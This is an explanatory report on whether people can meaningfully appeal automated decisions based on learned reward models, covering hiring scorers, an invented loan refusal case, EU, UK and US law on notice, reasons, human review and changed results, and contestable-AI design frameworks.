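# Contesting AI decisions: can learned reward models support a real appeal?

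## Automated decisions, appeals and learned reward models

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, wholly or mainly. Lenders use automated decisions to grant or refuse credit, employers to choose whom to interview, and public agencies to award benefits. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject. Many laws let decision subjects contest the result, and research on contestable AI tries to make those challenges work. Most of this research concerns software that applies rules or predicts events. Some newer systems instead use a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between outputs and which returns only a score. Whether anyone can usefully appeal against such a score is an open question.

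In two older disputes, people objected that they could not properly challenge an automated decision. In 2020, when COVID-19 restrictions kept students from sitting exams in person, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set their final grades. Students protested, and grades assessed by teachers replaced the algorithmic ones. According to Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, one of the main criticisms was that students had no way to appeal. In Houston, seven teachers and their union sued over a scoring system that the school district had used to end teachers' contracts. The company behind the system treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the teachers argued successfully that they could not "meaningfully challenge" their dismissal without access to them.

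### Contestation, appeal and recourse

Contestation, the broadest term in this field, covers any challenge to a decision, to the way a system reached it, or to the system itself. In the Ofqual protests, for example, students contested the whole method of grading, partly because they thought it discriminated by social background. People disagree about how much more the word should cover. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examined 65 submissions to the Australian government about its draft AI ethics framework. The submitters agreed that contestability protects individuals, but agreed on little else about its nature.

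To appeal a decision is to contest it before someone with the power to change it. Suppose a benefits office cuts a woman's payments because its records show a second job she never had, and she takes her tax statement to a tribunal. Her ground for appeal, the reason she gives for why the decision is wrong, is the false entry in those records.

Recourse consists of the steps a person can take to get a different decision later, taking the present one as correct. It is easy to confuse with an appeal because both can end in a better result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview stage, which she can act on by finding an internship. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white, she can't change that, but she has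 a ground for demanding that the employer revoke the decision. Huang and Grote note that the facts useful for recourse and the facts useful for contestation tend not to overlap, because the characteristics that a decision-maker must ignore are mostly ones that people cannot easily change. A company could therefore give rejected applicants very good recourse advice that doesn't help them appeal.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes seeking recourse from contesting a decision. In lending, an applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and she tries to change both that fact and the decision. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid, so only the decision has to change.

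### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a system produced its output, while a justification shows that a decision is right by some standard outside the system. In *Explanation and justification*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield illustrates the difference with a human loan officer. A brain scan taken while the officer considers an application might show that a certain region of her brain was instrumental in the refusal. Even if true, that would not be a reason to refuse a loan. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a reason, and one that the rules of the market allow. If the officer had staked the application in a poker game and lost, that would fully explain the refusal without justifying it.

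The same gap exists in automated decisions. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) describe a credit-scoring model that assesses an applicant with an income of 900 euros a month, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model's average output is 0.4. Her low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1, so her score is 0.8, and the lender refuses because that is above its threshold. This calculation explains the refusal, but even if it is correct, it doesn't establish whether two defaults should count for that much. In another of their examples, the lender tells an applicant that his debts exceed 45 percent of his income, the limit in its credit policy, which is based on national consumer-credit rules. This is a justification the applicant can dispute, and he immediately does so by pointing to a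 new permanent job.

Someone may thus understand a decision completely and be no closer to overturning it. *Beyond Explanation*, a 2026 paper on evidentiary rights, distinguishes asking "Why this decision?" from asking "Was it correct?" Usage of "justification" varies, and Huang and Grote reserve the word for the broader question of whether an organisation can defend using a model on a whole population. For a person contesting a single refusal, the relevant sense is the narrower one, whether that decision was correct.

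### What a reward model learns

The credit scorer in Tajouri and colleagues' example is a classifier trained on the files of past borrowers and a record of who defaulted. It estimates the probability that a new applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision correct, by the lender's own principles, when it matches whether the applicant will in fact repay, so a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. Both sides know that this is the question in dispute, though the answer may be hard to prove, since nobody observes the repayment of a loan that was never made.

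Developers train a reward model on preference data. They show people two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and record which one the people judged better. They then fit the model to give the preferred output the higher score, after which it can score any output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, also lists AI feedback as a source of preference labels. It calls the finished reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

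According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reward models are usually trained so that the difference between two scores predicts which option people prefer, and a single score has no meaning as a probability. If a reward model gives 2.3 to refusing a loan application and 1.9 to approving it, the 2.3 means nothing by itself. The gap of 0.4 predicts that the people who supplied the training data, or people like them, would prefer a refusal, but it does not predict whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

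The classifier learns what happened, while the reward model learns what people preferred. They differ more in their data than in their software, and some systems have features of both. LinkedIn's job-matching system, described in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), treats a member's application for a job as a positive example and a skipped or dismissed listing as a negative one. An application is both an event and a choice the member made. Similarly, when a hiring model learns from a firm's past hiring decisions, its labels look like outcomes but record which candidates the managers preferred.

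### Three routes from a reward to a decision

A learned reward can affect a decision about a person in three ways. It can score the options directly. It can be used to train a policy, the machine-learning term for a model that acts or answers, and the policy then decides. Or a model acting as a judge can score a person's work or posts, and someone else acts on the score. The evidence for the three is uneven, and nearly all of it comes from hiring.

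Direct scoring is the best documented approach. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at the job site Indeed that helps employers find candidates. For each candidate and vacancy, a small language model assigns probabilities to five grades, from 1 for a bad match to 5 for the best fit, and the score is the average grade weighted by those probabilities. A candidate with half the probability on grade 3 and half on grade 4 gets 3.5 and ranks below anyone with 3.6. Another language model assigned most of the training grades by judging how well the candidate suited the employer and how well the job suited the candidate. Where Indeed had records of how an employer and a candidate had dealt with each other, those records took precedence.

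In Indeed's older system, a language model judged the candidate against each of the employer's criteria separately, and a formula added up the verdicts with fixed weights. A candidate who saw that record could have shown that the verdict on a particular criterion was mistaken. The new model still takes the criteria as input but gives a single score for the whole, which leaves a candidate less to contest. The company had a good reason for the change, since qualifications interact in ways that a sum cannot capture. In a live experiment, the share of poor matches among the candidates shown to employers fell by 27.3 percent, and the share of reviewed candidates whom employers kept rose by 7.07 percent. The new model is weakest on close calls. For two candidates one grade apart, it put the higher-graded one first only about 61 to 64 percent of the time, compared with about 51 percent for the old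 formula.

Indeed's scorer closely resembles a reward model, but it learned from grades rather than from choices between pairs. For decisions this serious, systems that learn from pairwise choices have mostly remained in research. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), stakeholders compare pairs of policies for allocating donor hearts. Six measures describe each policy, including years of life gained per transplant and the survival rate on the waiting list, and a model infers how much weight each stakeholder gives each measure. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proposes a similar approach for housing homeless people in Los Angeles. Neither paper is evidence of a deployed system, and in both, people choose between policies rather than between patients or tenants.

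Job seekers have begun to sue over scores whose origin they cannot see. In January 2026 two applicants filed a class action against Eightfold, whose software vets candidates for large employers. They allege that it secretly gave applicants a "likelihood of success" score between 0 and 5 (National Law Review) and that applicants had no chance to view and correct the information about them (Fortune, 2026). The allegations do not establish what kind of model produced the scores. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Eightfold researchers Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, describes a Match Score for pairs of candidates and jobs as proprietary. An applicant who knows only that a score is proprietary cannot tell whether it reflects somebody's preferences or a record of who did well in the job.

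Once developers have trained a policy with a reward model, nobody needs to consult the reward model when the policy makes a decision, because the training has already shaped the policy's behaviour. Developers commonly train the language models behind chatbots this way, so an employer who asks one to assess a candidate is relying indirectly on the preferences of people who compared chatbot answers. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested this kind of use by asking Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to estimate how likely freelance programmers were to win projects on the platform Malt, using synthetic profiles shown first one at a time and then in groups of three to rank. This is the weakest of the evidence, because nobody appears to have traced a real decision about a real person back to the reward that trained the model. The connection is an inference from how developers build these systems.

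Models acting as judges are easier to find. In Indeed's older system, a language model assessed each candidate's profile, and its verdicts determined the ranking. Audits suggest that such verdicts can depend on more than the candidate's merits. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, found that the same numerical score means different things from one model to the next. When a model had to choose from a list, the strongest résumé was most likely to win if it came last. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring rounds in which a model shortlisted four of ten candidates, and found that models favoured résumés that they had been used to write. These tests and simulations show how a judge can go wrong, but not how often real applicants have lost jobs as a result. The link to a learned reward is also looser here, because preference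 training usually accounts for only some of a general-purpose judge's habits, and its instructions also affect the score.

### An invented loan refusal

In this invented case, a bank shows its loan officers two possible responses to each of several thousand old loan applications, one approving the loan and one refusing it. The officers pick the better response and give no reasons. The bank's developers train a reward model on these choices and use its scores to train a language model as a caseworker that decides new applications. A woman applies for a loan. Her income covers the repayments and she has never missed a loan payment, but her work record shows an eleven-month gap, when she was on parental leave. The caseworker refuses the loan. The bank has no written rule about gaps in employment, and no loan officer has seen her file.

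The officers may have tended to prefer refusal when a work record had a gap, and the reward model may have learned that preference, or the gap may have played no part. The bank could offer her recourse by suggesting that she apply again after another year of unbroken work, but that would assume the refusal was right, and she thinks it was wrong because she would have repaid the loan. If a classifier trained on repayment records had refused her, that claim would be central to her appeal. The caseworker learned from officers' choices, so her claim can be true even if the model did exactly what its developers trained it to do. Melbourne researchers writing in Pursuit ask on what grounds anyone can contest a decision when the algorithm has followed the process it was programmed to follow.

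She has some ordinary grounds for appeal. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on government AI systems, lists several ways in which a decision can be wrong, including false or incomplete data about the person and a system that does not properly reflect the law. If her file records the leave as unemployment, she can have the entry corrected. If the gap counted against her and the law forbids that, she has a strong case, but she is likely to have trouble showing that it counted. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that a person cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded, and here a rule about parental leave may never have existed except as a tendency across thousands of choices. A right to contest seems to assume that there is a reason to dispute, and it is unclear what that reason would be when the decision rests on a learned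 score.

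## What the law lets people contest

The legal rights of the woman in the invented loan case depend on where she lives. The law might entitle her to be told that software made the decision, to be given reasons for it, to have a person review it, or to have the result changed. Few laws provide all four rights, and the right to a changed result is the rarest. One way to compare these rights is to ask whether the bank could satisfy each one by telling her that the model scored approval lower than refusal.

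The leading cases concern credit bureaus, teacher ratings and Uber drivers' accounts. None of them involved a reward model, so applying them to one requires inference.

### Which decisions the law covers

The best-known right to contest is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging anyone's behaviour solely by automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 almost certainly covers the refusal the woman received.

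Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to put their side of the case and to contest the decision. The bank would probably rely on the contract exception, and would then have to give her all three rights.

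When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each company's duties are less clear. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored an applicant's likelihood of repaying, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, she could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

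A vendor that sells employers a reward model's scores seems to be in SCHUFA's position if the employers follow those scores closely. The bank's caseworker is a harder case, because the reward model was used only during training and produces no score when the caseworker decides, so *SCHUFA* would apply to the caseworker's output. If an outside firm had trained the reward model, that firm might have no legal duty to the woman.

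Britain loosened its rule on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. The safeguards, listed in Article 22C, are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a means of contesting the result. British applicants have therefore lost the general prohibition but kept most of their options after a refusal. British courts may take account of recent EU Court rulings but need not follow them.

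The EU may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The text would let a company decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in a marketing trade publication. This was still a proposal when the article appeared in August 2026.

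The United States has no general federal right of this kind. A person has to rely on a law that covers her type of decision, such as the rules on credit, or on a state law. If a public body made the decision, she may be able to use the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

### Notice

Someone who doesn't know that software made a decision is unlikely to ask for human intervention. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a company to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Even so, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's report on a survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026.

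The timing of a notice affects what a person can do with it. California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from 1 July 2027 to employers who discipline or dismiss workers. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post on the law, the employer must afterwards tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software, that a person found other evidence to support the output, and whom she can contact. An earlier bill, SB 7, would also have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it required notification for even the most innocuous tools. The new act dropped the advance notice, so a Californian worker will learn about the system only after being disciplined or dismissed.

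Telling someone "the model scored it lower" would meet a duty merely to notify them that a model was used, but not the GDPR's duty to describe the logic involved.

### Reasons

American credit law deals with the bank's answer most directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The regulation expressly treats it as insufficient to say that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. "The model scored it lower" means much the same as the second statement, so an American bank could not use it.

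Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must instead give reasons that are factors the system actually scored. To find them, the lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. It must disclose a factor even when the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" could be a complete and lawful reason.

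This method suits a scorecard on which every factor has its own points. A reward model gives a whole response one score, without separate points for each factor, so the lender would have to estimate which factors mattered. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, took the position that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular is only the agency's reading of the law, and the agency can withdraw it, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it is in the statute and the regulation.

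Regulation B gives no right of appeal against the refusal itself. An applicant who learns that the length of her employment counted against her can correct a wrong date, sue if she suspects discrimination, or apply elsewhere.

The EU Court of Justice recognised a comparable duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company behind the assessment would not explain it, partly because it said its method was a trade secret. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result.

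The Court also said that a company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company that believes part of the answer is a trade secret can't simply refuse to provide it, but must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests.

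"The model scored it lower" fails this test because it mentions neither the applicant's data nor how the model used them. "Without the eleven-month gap, we would have approved your loan" might well pass. If true, it would help the woman a great deal, because she would know what to dispute. But it would explain the decision without justifying it, since the bank would not have to show that a gap in employment should count against anyone.

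She probably could not also demand to see the loan officers' choices that the reward model learned from. The Court was concerned with how a company used a person's own data, and those choices are about other people's applications. Yet if the gap did count against her, it was because of the officers' choices. No court appears to have considered this.

Courts have begun to enforce the right to an explanation. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, as Rijo reports, and in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. The Dutch authority has drafted 31 pages of guidance on what such an explanation must contain but was still consulting on the draft in April 2026.

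#### The AI Act's right to explanation

The EU's AI Act adds another right to reasons, though it is hard to say whether anyone can use it yet. Under *Article 86*, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes online, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many systems for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The person must also consider that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

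Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a loan officer who reads a model's output and then refuses an application could owe the applicant an explanation. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, Article 86 would add little for a woman whose loan was refused by an AI system alone, but more for people whose cases a human also considered.

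An explanation such as "The model scored it lower" roughly describes the system's role but gives none of the main elements of the decision. BEUC argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also applies to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist so that people can use other rights. This reading is sensible, but BEUC campaigned for the article, and the Court decided the case under the GDPR alone.

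The timing is uncertain because of a 2026 amendment. The AI Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, and an Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave that date for Article 86. Then, in July 2026, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act. A law firm's alert, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), describes the regulation as the AI part of the package the Commission published in November 2025. The regulation does not amend Article 22 of the GDPR.

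The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not in the amended list of exceptions to the general start date (reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*). Read literally, the amended text means that Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it does not settle whether Article 86 has any effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the first section of Chapter III, which is postponed. A bank could argue that no credit scorer legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then.

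Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installed its AI caseworker in 2026 and never significantly changed the design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

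#### Reasons tied to a rule

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a different kind of explanation. Under Article 17, a hosting service must send the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must give the facts the service relied on, disclose any use of automated means, identify the law or contractual term at issue, and explain why the content violates it. A platform that uses a language model to judge posts must therefore connect each adverse verdict to a law or term, and cannot just report that the model scored the post lower.

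Article 17 covers restrictions that a service imposes because content is illegal or breaches its terms. This leaves a gap for learned rewards, because the article seems to apply less the more a system relies on predicted preferences alone. If a platform's ranking model puts a post near the bottom only because it predicts that users will prefer others, the platform has not claimed that the post broke a rule, and it probably owes no statement of reasons.

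Colorado is still working out how specific reasons must be. Its Department of Law has an interim draft, dated 6 October 2026, of rules under the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, summarises the comment she filed on that draft. She argues that telling a job applicant the employer considered "employment information" does not tell him what to investigate. If he is told the real reason, for example that his file showed four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, he can question the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. Thornhill also wants the state to distinguish the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's own reasons for acting on it. Under her proposals, which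 are not Colorado law, "The model scored it lower" would be inadequate because it gives the applicant nothing specific to investigate and does not explain why the institution acted on the score.

### Human review

In a decision of 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. Sterling described the penalty as the second-largest so far under the GDPR in a Reuters report on the decision, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

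EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, describes incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the main finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

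Uber has appealed, and a court may overturn the regulator's findings. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the company considers the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

The case is the closest that European enforcement has come to a decision based on other people's preferences. A customer rating records what a passenger thought of a driver, much as preference data record what somebody thought of an answer. The resemblance is limited because the software PPC Land describes acted when a rating or a suspicion of fraud crossed a threshold, which requires no reward model. In PPC Land's analysis, the GDPR prohibits neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them, and the case on automated decisions rested entirely on the lack of human involvement. If so, Uber could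 lawfully have deactivated a driver for low ratings, as long as a person had properly considered the case first and drivers had known how the system worked.

The legal test for properly considering a case developed mainly in guidance. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds, according to PPC Land, that reviewers must use their power to overrule when a case warrants it. In Britain, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

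A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score, but the guidance leaves open how much the reviewer must know about the reasons for it. Hennis, who writes for a firm that trains companies in AI compliance, proposes that the reviewer should see why the system flagged this particular person, not just that a score crossed a threshold. This is practical advice rather than law, and it would be hard to follow with a reward model.

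A reviewer who has only a score and the file can accept the score or read the file and decide for herself. In de novo review, the reviewer makes a fresh decision and gives no weight to the first one. The Working Party's instruction to consider all the relevant data comes close to this, but it doesn't require her to ignore the score. The law also leaves room for her to defer to the model, and there is evidence that human reviewers often do.

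California's SB 947 is more precise about what the reviewer must do. It covers systems that produce simplified outputs, including scores, so it would cover a reward model. An employer who relies primarily on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the output with supporting information. In summaries collected by SmarterArticles, law firms suggest interviewing witnesses or looking at the worker's personnel file, her work and what her colleagues wrote about it. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer finds misleading, incomplete or wrong, or that no other evidence supports.

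"The model scored it lower" clearly isn't enough under the act, because the employer needs evidence from outside the model, which is more than the GDPR expressly requires. The worker may never see that evidence. Her notice will state that a human corroborated the output, and on request she can get a description of the data about her that the system used, but in SmarterArticles' account she has no right to the reviewer's reasons. She also can't sue under the act, which the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce with penalties of up to 500 dollars per violation. An employer might also avoid the act by treating the score as one consideration among several and denying that it relied primarily on the system.

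The Digital Services Act allows software to remove a post without human review, but requires human involvement if the user complains. Platforms above a certain size must run a free internal complaints system, open to users for at least six months after a decision. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

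### A changed result

A person who has received notice, reasons and a human reviewer may still lose because there is no standard for judging the decision wrong. Legal scholars classify rights to contest by two features. The first is whether the law sets detailed rules for the challenge or only a general standard that someone else must fill in. The second, which bears directly on this problem, is whether the law is mainly procedural or also gives the person a substantive right, and with it a test for deciding who is correct.

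Combining the two features produces four types, each with an established example:

- **A general standard with procedure only.** Article 22(3) of the GDPR is the example. It gives people a right to contest but does not set out how a challenge should proceed or when it should succeed.
- **Detailed rules with procedure only.** American copyright law has a notice-and-takedown scheme. A copyright owner sends a notice, the platform removes the material, the uploader may send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material unless the owner sues. Nobody in this exchange has to decide whether the material infringed copyright.
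- **Detailed rules with a substantive right.** Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, an American who disputes a credit card charge writes to the card issuer within 60 days. The issuer has to investigate by a deadline, and the act defines what counts as a billing error.
- **A general standard with a substantive right.** Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can have search engines remove links to information about them that is, for instance, inaccurate or no longer relevant. The test is substantive but broad, and the procedure is largely up to the search engine.

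The classification is older than several of the laws on automated decisions, and some of those fit it only loosely. A reasonable placing would be:

| Right | Procedure | Test of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | General standard | None of its own |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | General standard | None of its own |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Detailed rules | The law or the platform's terms |
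| California SB 947 | Detailed rules, but the employer starts the review | Whether a human can corroborate the output |
| US due process | General standard | Very weak |

The table omits Regulation B and Article 86 of the AI Act because both give people reasons they can use in a challenge but no procedure for making one.

Of these, the Digital Services Act comes closest to guaranteeing a changed result. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that a post was neither illegal nor in breach of the terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, although that body cannot bind the platform. These appeals work because the platform's original decision had to cite a rule. The user can argue that the rule doesn't cover her post, and a reviewer can check the post against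 the rule.

#### The Houston teachers

The Houston teachers' lawsuit shows what happens when people have a right to a fair procedure but there is hardly any test of whether the decision itself was wrong. The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that constitutional due process entitled them to check a score that could lead to their dismissal. Earlier case law required employers to tell public employees in their position the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for them to show any error in it.

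The judge refused the district's request to dismiss this claim before trial. Errors could come from bad data or faulty code, the district did not verify the scores itself, and the teachers could not check the calculations because of the trade secrets of the company behind the system. The judge didn't order the company to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if the district wanted to rely on a secret method, the proper remedy would be to overturn its policy of firing teachers based on that method. The district settled before trial and agreed not to fire teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

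The teachers also argued that the system was too inaccurate to be a rational way of judging them, but they lost on that claim. Under the Constitution, a policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the judge accepted that even an imprecise system could meet that standard.

For a learned reward, the claim that the teachers lost may matter more than the one that survived. Suppose a public agency used a reward model to refuse benefits, then disclosed the model's weights, its code and the applicant's file. The applicant's expert could run the model and confirm that it produces her score. That would remove the objection that succeeded in Houston, and she could only argue that the model is a poor way to decide who should receive benefits, for which due process offers very little. Courts might ask for more when a system contains no stated criterion at all, as opposed to a secret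 one, but the Houston ruling does not establish that. The ruling also does not help against a private bank, because constitutional due process binds only public bodies.

#### Where a test could come from

The woman can contest her loan refusal under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, but the article does not define what would make the refusal wrong. Her claim that she would have repaid may not settle the appeal, because the bank's reward model learned what loan officers preferred. The reviewer could reasonably conclude that officers do prefer applicants without gaps in their work records.

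She would do better to rely on a standard from another law. Article 16 of the GDPR lets her correct a false entry in her file, but probably not the score itself, since a preference score has no true value to compare it with. Discrimination law offers a stronger standard, because a bank that marks people down for parental leave may be treating women worse than men, and a court can hold that unlawful whatever the officers preferred. To use it, she needs evidence that the gap counted against her or that the bank refuses women more often than comparable men. A right to an explanation might give her the first kind of evidence, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not entitle her to see data on other applicants.

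## What an appeal needs in order to work

Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires a bank to let people contest its automated decisions but leaves the bank to work out how. Researchers who design software began studying how to do this before the regulation applied, though at first they focused on expert users rather than loan applicants.

### From correcting a tool to contesting a decision

In 2017 Tad Hirsch and colleagues wrote about a system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. They saw a risk that someone would use its output "as a blunt assessment tool", and they wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. Lyons and colleagues list the four strategies Hirsch's group proposed: test the model to improve its accuracy, make its output legible with explanations and confidence scores, train the people who use it, and keep monitoring it for systemic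 problems. The therapist both uses the system and is assessed by it, and already knows what a good session looks like. A loan applicant rarely knows as much about lending, and recording her disagreement would not get her a loan. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, treats helping experts question a tool they use as quite distinct from helping decision subjects challenge what an organisation has decided about them.

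In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argues that the legal right to have a human intervene is weak in practice, because people may lack the information they need to use it and the human who intervenes may have biases of their own. Almada proposes "contestability by design", which requires that people be able to challenge a system at every stage of its life. Part of the idea is to have a representative sample of the people a system will affect help design it, so that they notice problems early and fewer people need to appeal. In the invented loan case, parents consulted by the bank might well have asked how its caseworker would treat parental leave. That would have been very useful before the refusal, but it does not help the woman now.

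Most of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied proposed handling appeals through the procedures that already exist for human decisions: an internal review first, then an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Many insisted on redress, such as a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the harm. The submissions treated explanations as necessary but seldom described them, and only a couple considered how someone might contest a decision inside the AI system itself. They came mainly from universities and companies, so they are poor evidence of what the people most exposed to automated decisions would want.

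*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature from 2016 to 2021 and combines it into a framework of five system features and six development practices. The features are built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices range from safeguards set before anyone builds the system to oversight by third parties. Some of the details are more useful than these headings, such as the recommendation that an organisation log the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules at the moment of each decision, because otherwise nobody can later reconstruct what happened. Alfrink and colleagues call the framework preliminary and say that it still needs testing in particular applications. It also doesn't separate what an appeal requires from what is merely good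 practice.

### The parts of a contestable system

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Imperial College London, describes a simpler model with five parts. Three belong to the organisation's system: a decision model M, which takes an input x and returns a decision M(x); an explanation method; and a redress method, which corrects whatever a successful challenge exposes. The fourth is a "ground generator", which belongs to the challenger, who may be a person or another computer system. For a loan applicant, it is mostly her own knowledge and paperwork. The fifth is a way for the two sides to exchange explanations and grounds, whether in ordinary conversation or in a fixed format.

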